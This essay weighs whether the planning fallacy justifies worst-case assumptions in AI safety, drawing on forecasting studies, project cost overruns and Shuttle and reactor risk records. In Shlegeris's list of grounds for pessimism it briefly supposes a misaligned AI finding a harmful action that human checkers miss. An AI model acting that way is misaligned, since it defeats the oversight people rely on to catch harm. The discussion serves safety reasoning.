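# The planning fallacy and safety margins as reasons for pessimistic assumptions in AI safety

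## The argument and the question it raises

The planning fallacy is the tendency to forecast one's own project more favourably than the record of similar projects warrants. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), where they observed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long their work will take, even after years of missed schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but the error also occurs when forecasters are penalised for estimating too low.

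Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, cite the planning fallacy as a reason for pessimism. They may mean that things will probably go somewhat worse than planned, or that one should assume the worst possible outcome. The second claim is much stronger, and evidence for the first does not necessarily support it.

### Shlegeris's list

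The argument appears in a very short form in a forum post by an AI safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris (2021), *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. (Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the goals that their makers intend.) Shlegeris had noticed that people in the field often propose to assume the worst, and that they run together several different grounds for doing so. He had made one such mistake himself a few days earlier. Five of the grounds get a paragraph or more each in his post:

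- An opponent is looking for your weak points: a misaligned AI may find the one harmful action that ten clever human checkers miss.
- Most of the possible outcomes are bad, so even a process with no hostile aim will probably land on a bad one.
- A solution to the hardest version of a problem also works on easier versions, which is why cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message.
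- Extra effort may make the most difference in situations that are worse than the one you expect.
- A hundred failures, each unlikely, can add up to a serious risk, so it is worth someone's time to stamp them out one by one ("Murphyjitsu").

Shlegeris gives the sixth ground one sentence. Ryan Greenblatt, who commented on the draft, notes that one can also claim that people are generally too optimistic, citing the planning fallacy as an example. Shlegeris adds no figures and does not discuss how much pessimism the claim would support. Later in the post, he writes five replies that defenders of these grounds should give when someone calls a scenario far-fetched, but none is for the planning fallacy.

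A reviewer of the post complained about this, saying that the post trails off and that items like the planning fallacy joined the list "with little time taken to place them in the context" of the others. Another reader was grateful to the post for clearing up a confusion they hadn't noticed. But the complaint is fair for the sixth item. A reply in the style of the other five might be, "Perhaps it is far-fetched, but plans like yours have usually turned out worse than the planners expected, and by about this much." To give that reply, a researcher needs a record of similar plans and a number taken from it, which someone facing an intelligent opponent does not need.

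### From a bias to an assumption

Greenblatt's remark is only a starting point. To get from there to assuming the worst, the argument would have to run roughly like this:

1. People who forecast their own projects tend to expect better results than similar projects have had.
2. Making advanced AI safe is a project of this kind, and the people working on it forecast it in the same way.
3. So their forecasts are probably too favourable.
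4. Anyone who knows that a forecast is too favourable should plan on a less favourable one.
5. Therefore AI safety researchers should assume that things will go as badly as they could.

There is good evidence for the first premise, and a plausible explanation. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways of forecasting, which later writers call the inside view and the outside view. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case at hand, such as the steps, the staff and the foreseeable snags, while one taking the outside view asks how similar past cases turned out. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because that view ties predictions to plans and scenarios.

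Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the trouble with a building that will be ready on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather stays normal. Each disturbance is unlikely, yet the chance that at least one occurs may be large. With ten independent disturbances, each with a probability of 5 per cent, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A planner who considers the ten one at a time, and reasonably dismisses each, never meets that figure. Nor does adding some slack usually help enough, since the padded estimate tends to stay too close to the original one. (Murphyjitsu rests on the same arithmetic, although Shlegeris draws from it a list of things to fix and not a forecast.)

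Greenblatt's wording is broader than the planning fallacy. "People are too optimistic" describes optimism bias, a systematic error towards favourable forecasts, whatever its cause. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, uses "optimism bias" only for sincere error. He calls deliberate distortion "strategic misrepresentation" and thinks it dominates in very large projects, where a low estimate helps to win approval. The cause matters for the remedy, because a sincerely mistaken planner may welcome a correction, while one who chose the low figure on purpose has a motive to resist it.

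Premise 2 is shakier. The outside view requires a reference class of completed cases from which to forecast a new one, and nobody has yet made a superhuman AI safe. The class would have to consist of something else, such as software projects, research programmes or, in Greenblatt's version, human plans in general. Kahneman, writing in McKinsey Quarterly, claims only that the outside view indicates roughly where the answer lies, and only "if the reference class is properly chosen". Kahneman and Tversky concede that many problems are essentially unique, with little or no relevant record to consult, such as predicting when someone will find a cure for leukaemia.

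AI safety may be a problem of that sort. But Kahneman and Lovallo report that decision makers strongly tend to see their problems as unique, so a researcher's sense that AI has no precedent is weak evidence.

Whether people are too optimistic can also depend on whose task they are forecasting. In experiments reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), people underestimated how long they would take over their own tasks, but observers overestimated how long other people would take. Premise 2 therefore fits a researcher judging her own safety scheme much better than it fits an outside critic, who may well err in the opposite direction.

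Even if both premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because step 4 calls for a less favourable forecast and step 5 requires the least favourable one. A known average error supports only a correction in proportion to it. In one study by Buehler and colleagues, students expected on average to finish a thesis in 33.9 days and took 55.5. That result supports adding about 64 per cent to the next student's estimate, so that 30 days becomes 49, but it does not support assuming that the thesis will never be finished.

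Few writers are more pessimistic about AI than Eliezer Yudkowsky, but in *Planning Fallacy* he recommends only correcting for the bias. He warns that the outside view will give an answer that sounds "hideously long" and tells the reader to accept it, though that answer is still an estimate of how long the project will take, without an added safety margin.

A worst-case assumption, by contrast, means reasoning as if the worst possibility under consideration will occur, whatever its probability. The cryptographer in Shlegeris's example admits that nobody is spying on most messages but designs for a spy anyway, so better statistics about eavesdropping would not change the design. The cryptographer also limits which possibilities to consider, assuming that the eavesdropper reads every message but not that the eavesdropper already has the secret key, because no cipher could protect against that.

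The method has sharp critics when it is used without such limits or reasons. In *Worst-Case Thinking*, which is mainly about terrorism, the security writer Bruce Schneier describes it as imagining the worst outcome and then "acting as if it were a certainty". He objects that it counts what could go wrong but leaves out the costs of the precautions.

A safety margin is an option between using the corrected estimate and assuming the worst case. It is the gap a designer deliberately leaves between the expected demand or risk and the level at which the design fails or the risk becomes unacceptable. A bridge that is expected to carry 20 tonnes and would fail at 50 has a margin of 30 tonnes. The margin is added to a corrected estimate because a single case can turn out worse than the average. The margin is finite, and somebody has to choose its size and provide the resources for it. The planning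 fallacy might therefore justify a correction, a margin or a worst-case assumption, and Greenblatt's sentence doesn't specify which.

### Three errors behind "too optimistic"

The right remedy depends on what is wrong with the forecast. The simplest fault, and the one the planning fallacy describes most directly, is a central estimate that is too low, as it was for the thesis students. The remedy is to raise the estimate by the typical past error.

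A forecaster can also make an accurate central estimate but give too narrow a range around it. Kahneman and Tversky review studies in which people chose ranges that they were 98 per cent sure would contain the true value. The true value should have fallen outside these ranges on about 2 per cent of questions, but it typically did so on more than 25 per cent. Moving the central estimate doesn't correct this, so the forecaster has to widen the range, if possible towards the spread of results in the reference class.

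A range that is too narrow understates the chance of good surprises as well as bad ones, so it is not necessarily optimistic. The uncertainty it leaves out is a reason for caution when erring in one direction does much more harm than erring in the other. Making a bridge too weak can kill people, for example, while making it stronger than necessary only wastes some steel. Greater uncertainty then calls for a larger safety margin, even if the central estimate stays the same.

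The third fault is to leave out extreme events. An expert who forecasts a firm's revenue will usually assume normal conditions, and may not consider war, depression or sabotage. Kahneman and Tversky call this "conditionality" and count it among the causes of narrow ranges. It deserves separate treatment because widening the range may not fix it. A wider range that still assumes ordinary years leaves out war, so the forecaster has to name the excluded events and estimate them separately.

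Records of past projects can also leave out unfinished ones. Buehler and colleagues had to exclude four students from the 55.5-day average because they had not finished when the record-keeping stopped, so a correction based on that average allows for late theses but not for abandoned ones.

For rare disasters, the omission can matter more than everything else in the estimate. In *My adventures in demonology*, Anders Sandberg describes a paper he and colleagues wrote on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. They found that when an analysis puts a risk extremely low, the chance of a mistake in the analysis can exceed that risk. Let *p* be the calculated probability of disaster, *e* the chance that the calculation is unsound, and *q* the probability of disaster if it is unsound. The total risk is then (1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*. If *p* is one in a billion, *e* is one in ten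 thousand and *q* is one in a thousand (invented but plausible numbers), the second term is one in ten million, a hundred times the first. Adding a percentage to *p* to correct for ordinary optimism would not reveal this. Sandberg recommends bounding the risk with several independent arguments, so that one mistake cannot invalidate them all.

This third fault comes closest to justifying worst-case assumptions, because it concerns outcomes that ordinary forecasts leave out. The planning literature also helps least with this fault, because an average of completed projects includes few or no catastrophes.

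### Belief and effort

Mary Phuong, who also commented on Shlegeris's draft, proposed sorting the reasons for pessimism by two questions. The first is when you should believe that things will go badly because they actually will. The second is when you should focus on the cases where things go badly, however likely those cases are.

An intelligent opponent, or a set of outcomes that are mostly bad, is a reason to believe a pessimistic assumption. The cryptographer's search for a general solution and the search for the place where work makes the most difference are about what to work on. Murphyjitsu is also mainly about what to work on, since Shlegeris has its defender concede that the particular failure "probably won't come up". The planning fallacy bears on belief, because it gives a researcher grounds to think her forecast is too optimistic, but it doesn't help her choose what to work on.

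The two questions are related in a way that can mislead. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, on which extra work changes the odds most when they are about even. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent should then concentrate on situations worse than she expects. If she corrects for the planning fallacy and raises her estimate to 60 per cent, she should instead concentrate on situations somewhat better than she expects, because extra work still matters most at roughly even odds and her forecast is now worse than that.

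## How far planners underestimate time and cost

Kahneman and Tversky described the planning fallacy in a 1977 report, published in 1979, but offered few measurements of it. They mentioned scientists and writers who miss their schedules, and cited one study, by J. B. Kidd, of engineers who underestimated how long power station repairs would take. Correcting a forecast in proportion to its usual error requires knowing how large that error is. Psychologists later measured it by asking people when they would finish a task and then recording when they did, while researchers on infrastructure compared the budgets of large projects with their final costs.

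### Forecasts of one's own work

Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada, all in the last semester of an honours thesis course. An interviewer asked each student for the most accurate forecast they could give of when they would finish, and for two other dates, one assuming that nothing would go wrong and one assuming that everything would. On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days but took 55.5. The course coordinator noted when each thesis came in, so the results did not depend on the students' memories.

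The best-case forecasts averaged 27.4 days and the worst-case forecasts 48.6. The average thesis took a week longer than the average worst-case forecast. Eleven of the 37 students finished by the date they had called realistic, and 18, about half, finished by their worst-case date. If the students had really allowed for everything going wrong, almost all of them should have finished before their worst-case dates.

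The gap of a week is small enough to be chance in a sample of this size, so the study does not establish that people's worst cases are too early on average. But it shows that the worst-case dates gave very little protection. They were also no more accurate than the realistic dates, missing by an average of 23.2 days in either direction, compared with 22.6. When students tried to be pessimistic, some overshot, and their errors partly cancelled out those of students who were still too hopeful.

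Students who gave longer realistic forecasts than their classmates generally took longer (the correlation was 0.77). A correction can therefore move all the forecasts later and keep their order.

Buehler and colleagues went on to study smaller tasks, with these results:

| Task | Forecast (days) | Actual (days) | Overrun | Finished by forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 64% | 30% |
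| Schoolwork planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 84% | 37% |
| Other tasks planned for the coming week, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 84% | 43% |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 18% | 44% |
| Computer tutorial lasting about an hour | 5.5 | 6.8 | 24% | 29% |

All of these results show underestimation, but the size varies too much for any one of the percentages to serve as a general correction. Some of the variation may arise because students in the study with the 18 per cent overrun wrote down their deadline before making a forecast, while those in the study with the 84 per cent overruns mentioned any deadline only afterwards.

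Missing one's own forecast is also less serious than missing a deadline. In the second study, students whose schoolwork had a deadline had an average of 12.9 days until it was due. They expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. The delay used up about five of the seven spare days they had expected, but four in five students still handed the work in on time.

The students seem to have believed their forecasts, rather than giving them to look efficient. In the second study, the researchers told half of the students that they would check the forecasts for accuracy, and this made no difference. The students were also 74 per cent sure, on average, that they would finish their schoolwork by the date they gave, but only 37 per cent of the projects were finished by then.

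In the third study, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while making such a forecast. Plans for doing the work took up 71 per cent of the thoughts, possible problems 3 per cent, and problems with earlier projects 1 per cent. Yet when asked, most of the students could remember being late. When explaining their own lateness, more than a friend's, they tended to blame temporary causes specific to that project, which would give them no reason to expect a delay on the next one.

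The fourth study tested whether reminding people of their record would improve their forecasts. Students had one or two weeks to complete the computer tutorial. One group only made a forecast. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments, and their forecasts were still about a day too early on average. A third group recalled their record and also described how they could end up finishing the tutorial at their usual time. In that group the bias almost vanished, and 60 per cent finished by the date they had forecast, compared with 29 per cent of the group that only made a forecast. But the typical error was about two days in all three groups. Some of the third group's forecasts were too late.

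A forecast based only on the students' past record would have been much too pessimistic here, even though the record was real. They said they usually finished assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished this one several days before it.

### Imagining the worst

If people forecast from a hopeful story, an obvious remedy is to have them write a gloomy one. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tried this in a series of experiments, reported in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*. In the first, 81 students each picked an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic story of how they would complete it. The realistic stories resembled the best-case ones and contained half a problem each on average, compared with nearly six in the worst-case stories.

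The students then forecast when they would really finish. Those who had just described six things going wrong expected to finish 1.4 days before the deadline, compared with 1.5 days for those who had just described a smooth run. On average, the students finished almost exactly at the deadline. One in five missed it, though no student had forecast doing so.

The students had rated the worst-case stories as far-fetched, which could explain why they ignored them, so Newby-Clark and colleagues varied the stories' plausibility in a later experiment on income tax returns. Hopeful stories influenced forecasts more when they were plausible, but plausible gloomy stories had no more influence than implausible ones. People did take gloomy stories into account when forecasting for somebody else. The researchers concluded that people disregard bad scenarios about their own work because they want to succeed,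 and not only because the scenarios are improbable.

If AI safety researchers respond as students do, writing down frightening scenarios may not make them less optimistic. A researcher could describe in detail how her own plan might fail and still expect about what she expected before.

People's worst-case dates showed no consistent bias. In the first of these experiments they were too pessimistic by about a day. In the third they were nearly right on average, and much closer than the best-case dates. For the thesis students they were, if anything, too optimistic. The assignments had deadlines, which probably limited how late they could run, while the theses had no external deadline. An imagined worst case therefore has no fixed probability of being exceeded, and it can't serve as a safety margin until someone has compared it with results.

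*From Origami to Software Development*, a review by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), found that people often overestimate how long short tasks will take. A student site at Colby College describes an experiment by Rodon and Meyers in which people expected web searches to take longer than they did. These results concern time spent on the task, while Buehler and colleagues asked when people would be done. Their tutorial took about an hour, but the students took nearly a week to finish it. Most of that week must have gone on other things, so an error about the finishing date is weak evidence of whether the students misjudged the work itself.

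The exception for short tasks gives little reassurance to someone planning a multi-year research programme, but it does show that people are not overoptimistic about everything they do.

### What large projects cost

Large construction projects still have substantial overruns, even though they have engineers, accountants and consultants to help with forecasts, which students predicting their homework do not. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the estimated and actual construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth 90 billion dollars in total. They used the estimate that decision makers had when they decided to build, adjusted for inflation, and expressed the overrun as a percentage of the estimate.

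Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of the projects, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. Overruns averaged 45 per cent for rail projects, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results vary around their average, was 39 percentage points for the whole sample and 62 for bridges and tunnels. A planner who added the average overrun to a tunnel budget would therefore still often be far off.

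The overruns did not shrink over the 70 years covered by the sample, and the article concludes that forecasters have learned nothing. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the test included only the 111 projects with a known year for the decision to build, and overruns vary so much that it could easily miss a modest improvement. A second test, which used the year of completion for 246 projects, also found no trend.

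Flyvbjerg has since collected results from more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. He and Dan Gardner presented them in the book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), and gave the main figures in a summary for the Next Big Idea Club. Nearly 48 per cent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 per cent finish on budget and on time, and 0.5 per cent do both and also deliver the benefits that their planners expected. The last figure is so low partly because a project that narrowly misses one of the three targets is counted the same as one that misses all three by a wide margin. The 2002 article had left open whether private projects do any better than public ones. The Wall Street Journal's *‘How Big Things Get Done’ Review* (2023) reports that businesses misjudge costs and risks as readily as governments.

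More detail comes from a preprint by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*. Its main argument is that projects go better when builders assemble them from identical units, as they do with solar farms. To test this, they compared costs in 11,011 projects of 23 types, starting from the estimate at the final investment decision and again excluding inflation. A selection of the types:

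| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun | Share with overrun above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Bridges | 61 | 26% | 21% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
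| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Across all 23 types, the mean overrun is about 52 per cent, but only 5,596 of the 11,011 projects, or 51 per cent, went over budget. In this sample, unlike the 2002 transport sample, a project was about as likely to stay within its budget as to exceed it. The mean is high because the overruns were much larger than the savings, so these figures do not support the claim that most plans go wrong.

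Information technology is the clearest example of a few projects raising the average. Its mean overrun is 73 per cent, but fewer than one project in five overran by more than 50 per cent, so a minority of enormous overruns must account for much of the mean. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the overruns of every project type except the four that are easiest to build from standard units. In such a distribution, extreme results are common enough to dominate the average. Here the tail is so heavy that the distribution has no finite mean. Taken literally, this implies that the sample's average overrun would not settle at a fixed value as more projects were added, and that one more disaster could raise it considerably.

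Cost overruns vary widely even within a narrow type of project. Among the 22 Olympic Games listed in *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time* (2026), overruns range from 2 per cent, for Beijing in 2008 and PyeongChang in 2018, to 720 per cent, for Montreal in 1976. The average is 161 per cent, or 135 per cent without Montreal. Montreal took 30 years to pay off the debt, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024). Budgeting for the average overrun would have set aside far too much money for Beijing and PyeongChang and far too little for Montreal.

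The sample of 2026 may even make planners look better than they are. Flyvbjerg and colleagues included only projects with reliable written records, and they point out that organisations that keep good records and are willing to share them are probably better managed than most. They also say that other researchers should repeat the test on their own data, which is a fair request because so many of the best-known overrun figures come from one group.

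### The dispute over the overrun figures

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked both the methods and the conclusions of that group's 2002 article. They said it offered a false choice between error and lying that doesn't fit how large infrastructure is commissioned and built, and they compared its conclusions to fake news. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, went further and argued that the data used to explain overruns by the planning fallacy rest on "methodological artifacts".

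Flyvbjerg, Ansar and eleven colleagues (2019) replied in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, accusing their critics in turn of introducing statistical error into the field. Later in the exchange, Flyvbjerg's side complained that the critics had not answered its statistical objections and took their silence as an admission. Neither side seems to have changed the other's view much.

Some of the disagreement in this field is about which estimate to compare with the final cost. A project has many estimates, from an early sketch to the signed contract, and the later ones are usually more accurate. The Suez Canal cost 20 times its earliest estimate but only three times the estimate made in the year before construction began. Both figures are correct, but either can mislead without the date of its estimate, because the choice of estimate affects how competent the planners look.

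Project promoters objected that Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl's starting point for measuring overruns was unfairly early. The researchers replied that they wanted to know whether decision makers had good information, and an estimate produced after the decision could not have informed it. Starting later would also hide any costs that came to light just after approval. According to the 2026 preprint, starting earlier, with a draft business case, would make the overruns much larger.

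Promoters also object that projects change after the estimate is made. The Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences that were not in its estimate. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl reply that promoters often leave such items out because a cheaper plan wins approval more easily, and then add them later. That may be true of many projects, but when a city does decide later to buy a better railway, the extra cost is not a forecasting error. We can't distinguish the two cases from the percentage overrun alone.

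For the argument about AI, the decision to build is the right point from which to measure overruns, because a developer or regulator has to decide using the forecast available at the time. A better forecast from engineers two years later would come too late to help. The objection that projects change along the way is harder to dismiss for AI, because developers often change their aims partway through, and some "overruns" in software projects are really new features.

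### Misjudgement, deliberate understatement and selection

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl concluded that the main cause of the overruns was lying, which they defined as making a statement intended to deceive. They reached this conclusion by ruling out honest error. If forecasters were merely unlucky or poorly equipped, they argued, about as many estimates would be too high as too low. They also argued that sincerely optimistic forecasters would have learned better within 70 years.

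The evidence that forecasters lie is mostly indirect. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects. Several said they had had to "cook" their forecasts to satisfy superiors, and one had repeatedly lowered the cost and raised the passenger numbers for an elected official who wanted a project to go ahead. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl also cite the Channel Tunnel, which cost twice its forecast. Its owner, Eurotunnel, had told investors in 1987 that 10 per cent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances.

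Incentives might also explain why roads overrun less than railways. In the United States, most highway money reaches the states by formula, while rail projects more often have to win a vote or a competition for grants. The article offers this as speculation, and the greater complexity of rail and tunnel projects might explain the difference instead. The researchers say they have not given final proof that lying is the main cause.

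Their argument against sincere optimism assumes that people learn from missed forecasts, and the experiments give good reason to doubt this. Students who had often been late explained each case as an exception, and students who had just recalled their record still made hopeful forecasts. Kahneman and Tversky compared such errors to visual illusions, which persist even when the viewer knows about them. A profession could therefore stay sincerely optimistic for 70 years. The students also had no project to sell, so deliberate understatement cannot account for their errors.

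Both sides of the "error or lie" debate overlook that the projects that get built can run over budget even when forecasts are honest and right on average. Authorities tend to build the projects that look cheapest for what they offer, which favours projects whose costs were underestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this general effect "the optimizer's curse", and Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, applied the same reasoning to transport.

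Suppose that a city is choosing between three designs for a bridge. Each would really cost £100 million. The estimate for each is equally likely to be £80 million, £100 million or £120 million, independently of the others, so the estimates are right on average. The city chooses the design with the lowest estimate. With three designs, the chance that at least one estimate is £80 million is 1 − (2/3)³, or 19/27. The chance that all three are £120 million is 1/27. In the remaining 7/27 of cases the lowest estimate is £100 million. The winning estimate is therefore, on average,

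(19 × 80 + 7 × 100 + 1 × 120) / 27 ≈ £86.7 million.

The bridge costs £100 million, about 15 per cent more than the accepted estimate. The city exceeds its budget 70 per cent of the time and comes in below it 4 per cent of the time, though nobody has lied or been too optimistic. The two rejected estimates average £106.7 million, which is too high, but nobody finds out because those bridges are never built. Any study of completed projects will also miss these overestimates.

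With ten designs instead of three, the gap grows to about 24 per cent. With three designs and estimates of £95 million, £100 million or £105 million, it shrinks to about 3 per cent. So the effect is large when there are many candidates and the estimates are rough.

Selection undermines the claim that honest errors must scatter around zero, because that claim holds only for all the estimates together, not for the winners alone. The effect would also persist for decades unless estimates became more accurate or planners allowed for it. But selection can't explain everything. It can't by itself produce an overrun larger than the errors in the original estimates, so a nuclear plant that costs more than double its budget must have started with a very bad estimate. It also doesn't explain the thesis students' underestimates, because they were not choosing between theses when the interviewer called.

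If misjudgement causes the underestimates, adding the typical past error to new estimates removes the bias on average, though individual estimates will still be too high or too low. The same happened when the students connected their past record with the tutorial. The correction also depends on forecasters continuing to estimate in the same way once it is in use.

Relying on a fixed margin is a mistake when planners deliberately understate costs. A promoter who knows that the treasury will add 30 per cent to every estimate can lower the estimate to compensate before submitting it, or leave out another item. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl therefore recommend outside checks and penalties for estimates that were foreseeably wrong, including criminal penalties in some cases.

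When selection causes the underestimate, the person making the choice should correct it by moving the winning estimate towards the average for comparable options, and should move it further when the estimates are less reliable. In the bridge example, the designs really cost the same, so the best forecast for the winner is £100 million whatever its estimate was. Adding a fixed percentage to all three estimates would be wrong, because they are unbiased before the choice is made.

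An overrun record combines the effects of these causes. This isn't a problem if the next project will go through the same process, with similar forecasters, similar pressure to win approval and a similar choice between candidates. A city planning its next railway can use the figures for past railways without knowing how much of the 39 per cent was due to wishful thinking. But an AI safety researcher who applies the same figure to a private forecast, for a plan she isn't trying to sell and didn't choose from several candidates, would be correcting partly for faults that her forecast may not have.

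Suppose a safety team compares eight proposals and pursues the one that seems most likely to work. Its estimate for that proposal is probably too high, even if the team judged all eight without bias. People have little experience of making advanced AI safe, so these estimates are likely to be rough, and the team should lower its estimate for the chosen proposal by a correspondingly large amount.

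## How far experts underestimate the chance of failure

Evidence that people underestimate how long projects take doesn't establish that they underestimate the chance of accidents. A student who expects to finish a thesis in a month finds out fairly soon whether she was right, but an engineer who puts the chance of a rocket exploding at 1 in 1,000 learns very little from one successful launch, because the launch would probably have succeeded even if the true chance were 1 in 20. An underestimate of risk can therefore go unnoticed through many successes. Detecting it requires the record of a technology that people have used often and that has sometimes failed.

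### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight, in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, and discussed NASA's risk estimates in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management was right, he noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

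By February 2011 NASA had flown the Shuttle 132 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of 1 loss in 66 flights. If management's figure had been correct, the chance of losing two or more in that many flights would have been about one in a million. Using the engineers' figure, the chance would have been 38 per cent, so the record is compatible with their estimate.

But the record averages over 30 years in which NASA kept changing the vehicle. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, estimated the shuttle's risk at earlier dates by applying NASA's latest probabilistic risk assessment to the older designs. Such an assessment estimates the probability of each sequence of events that could cause an accident, then adds up these probabilities. The estimated risk was about 1 in 10 for each of the first 25 flights and 1 in 90 by 2011, according to a newspaper report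 that Pearlman (2011) reposted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*. On that basis, the engineers' estimate was about ten times too low for the early flights, and management's about ten thousand times too low.

The retrospective figure is also only an estimate, made by people who knew how both accidents had happened. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and it lost one. The chance of losing one or none was about 27 per cent, so the record is consistent with the figure but doesn't confirm it.

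Several groups had tried to predict the risk in advance. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a paper funded by NASA, set out their results:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | The same approach, with more use of data | 1 in 35 |
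| 1995 | NASA's first in-house risk assessment, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar assessment | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full assessments made after the loss of Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| 2011 | Retrospective estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |

NASA's range safety officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. Each Shuttle used two such rockets, so his figure implies a risk of about 1 in 25 per flight from the boosters alone. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that with a crew on board the "probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

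The rocket record and the prediction of 1983 gave NASA evidence of the Shuttle's real risk at the time, although the programme manager said in 2011 that there had been no way to know it. Benjamin and colleagues also point out that, before each accident, people at NASA knew of the hazard that caused it. They knew that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated the chance of disaster, partly because earlier flights had gone well.

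Those successes were weak evidence of safety, because even at a risk of 1 in 25 per flight, NASA would have had a 38 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last one without a loss. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after the accidents had revealed its main causes.

Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure but did not choose between them. Managers may have exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to keep government funding, or they may have believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. NASA had a public position to protect, because it had assured Americans in 1981 that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

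Motive can't account for all of the underestimation. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer estimated a failure chance of 1 in 10,000 and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Williams, Ross and Nieberding report in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that the assessments specialists carried out in the 1990s, after Challenger had embarrassed the agency, were still many times too favourable. They blame much of the error on models that calculate how often components fail but leave out human mistakes, which cause most launch failures.

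Benjamin and colleagues estimated how much of the risk a good analyst would have missed. They took the risk just before Challenger's last flight, as calculated in hindsight, and subtracted the part NASA learned about only from the two accidents. A detailed assessment in 1986 could have found the remainder, which was about a fifth of the total. It would therefore still have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five, a serious error but far smaller than management's.

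### Nuclear reactors

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full assessment of the risk of a core melt, an accident in which a nuclear reactor's fuel overheats and melts. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, or four times the predicted rate.

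Three accidents give only a rough estimate of the rate. The predicted rate implies about 0.75 accidents in that time, with about a 4 per cent chance of three or more. This is fairly strong evidence that the prediction was too low for the world's reactors, but the result depends heavily on which accidents and reactors count.

The study was about American reactors, for example, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. Leaving out Chernobyl but keeping all the reactor-years reduces the count to two accidents, and the chance of two or more at the predicted rate is about 17 per cent. The count could also be too low. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident because a single event started it, but they note that there were three separate melts. Counting each melt gives five in all, or about 1 in 3,000 reactor-years, although the three at Fukushima were not independent.

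The average also obscures improvements over time. Two of the accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000, and only one in the following 11,000. After Three Mile Island, engineers redesigned control rooms to help operators see what was going wrong, and changes like this may have made later reactors safer than the average suggests. However, splitting the record shortly after the second accident exaggerates the difference between the two periods.

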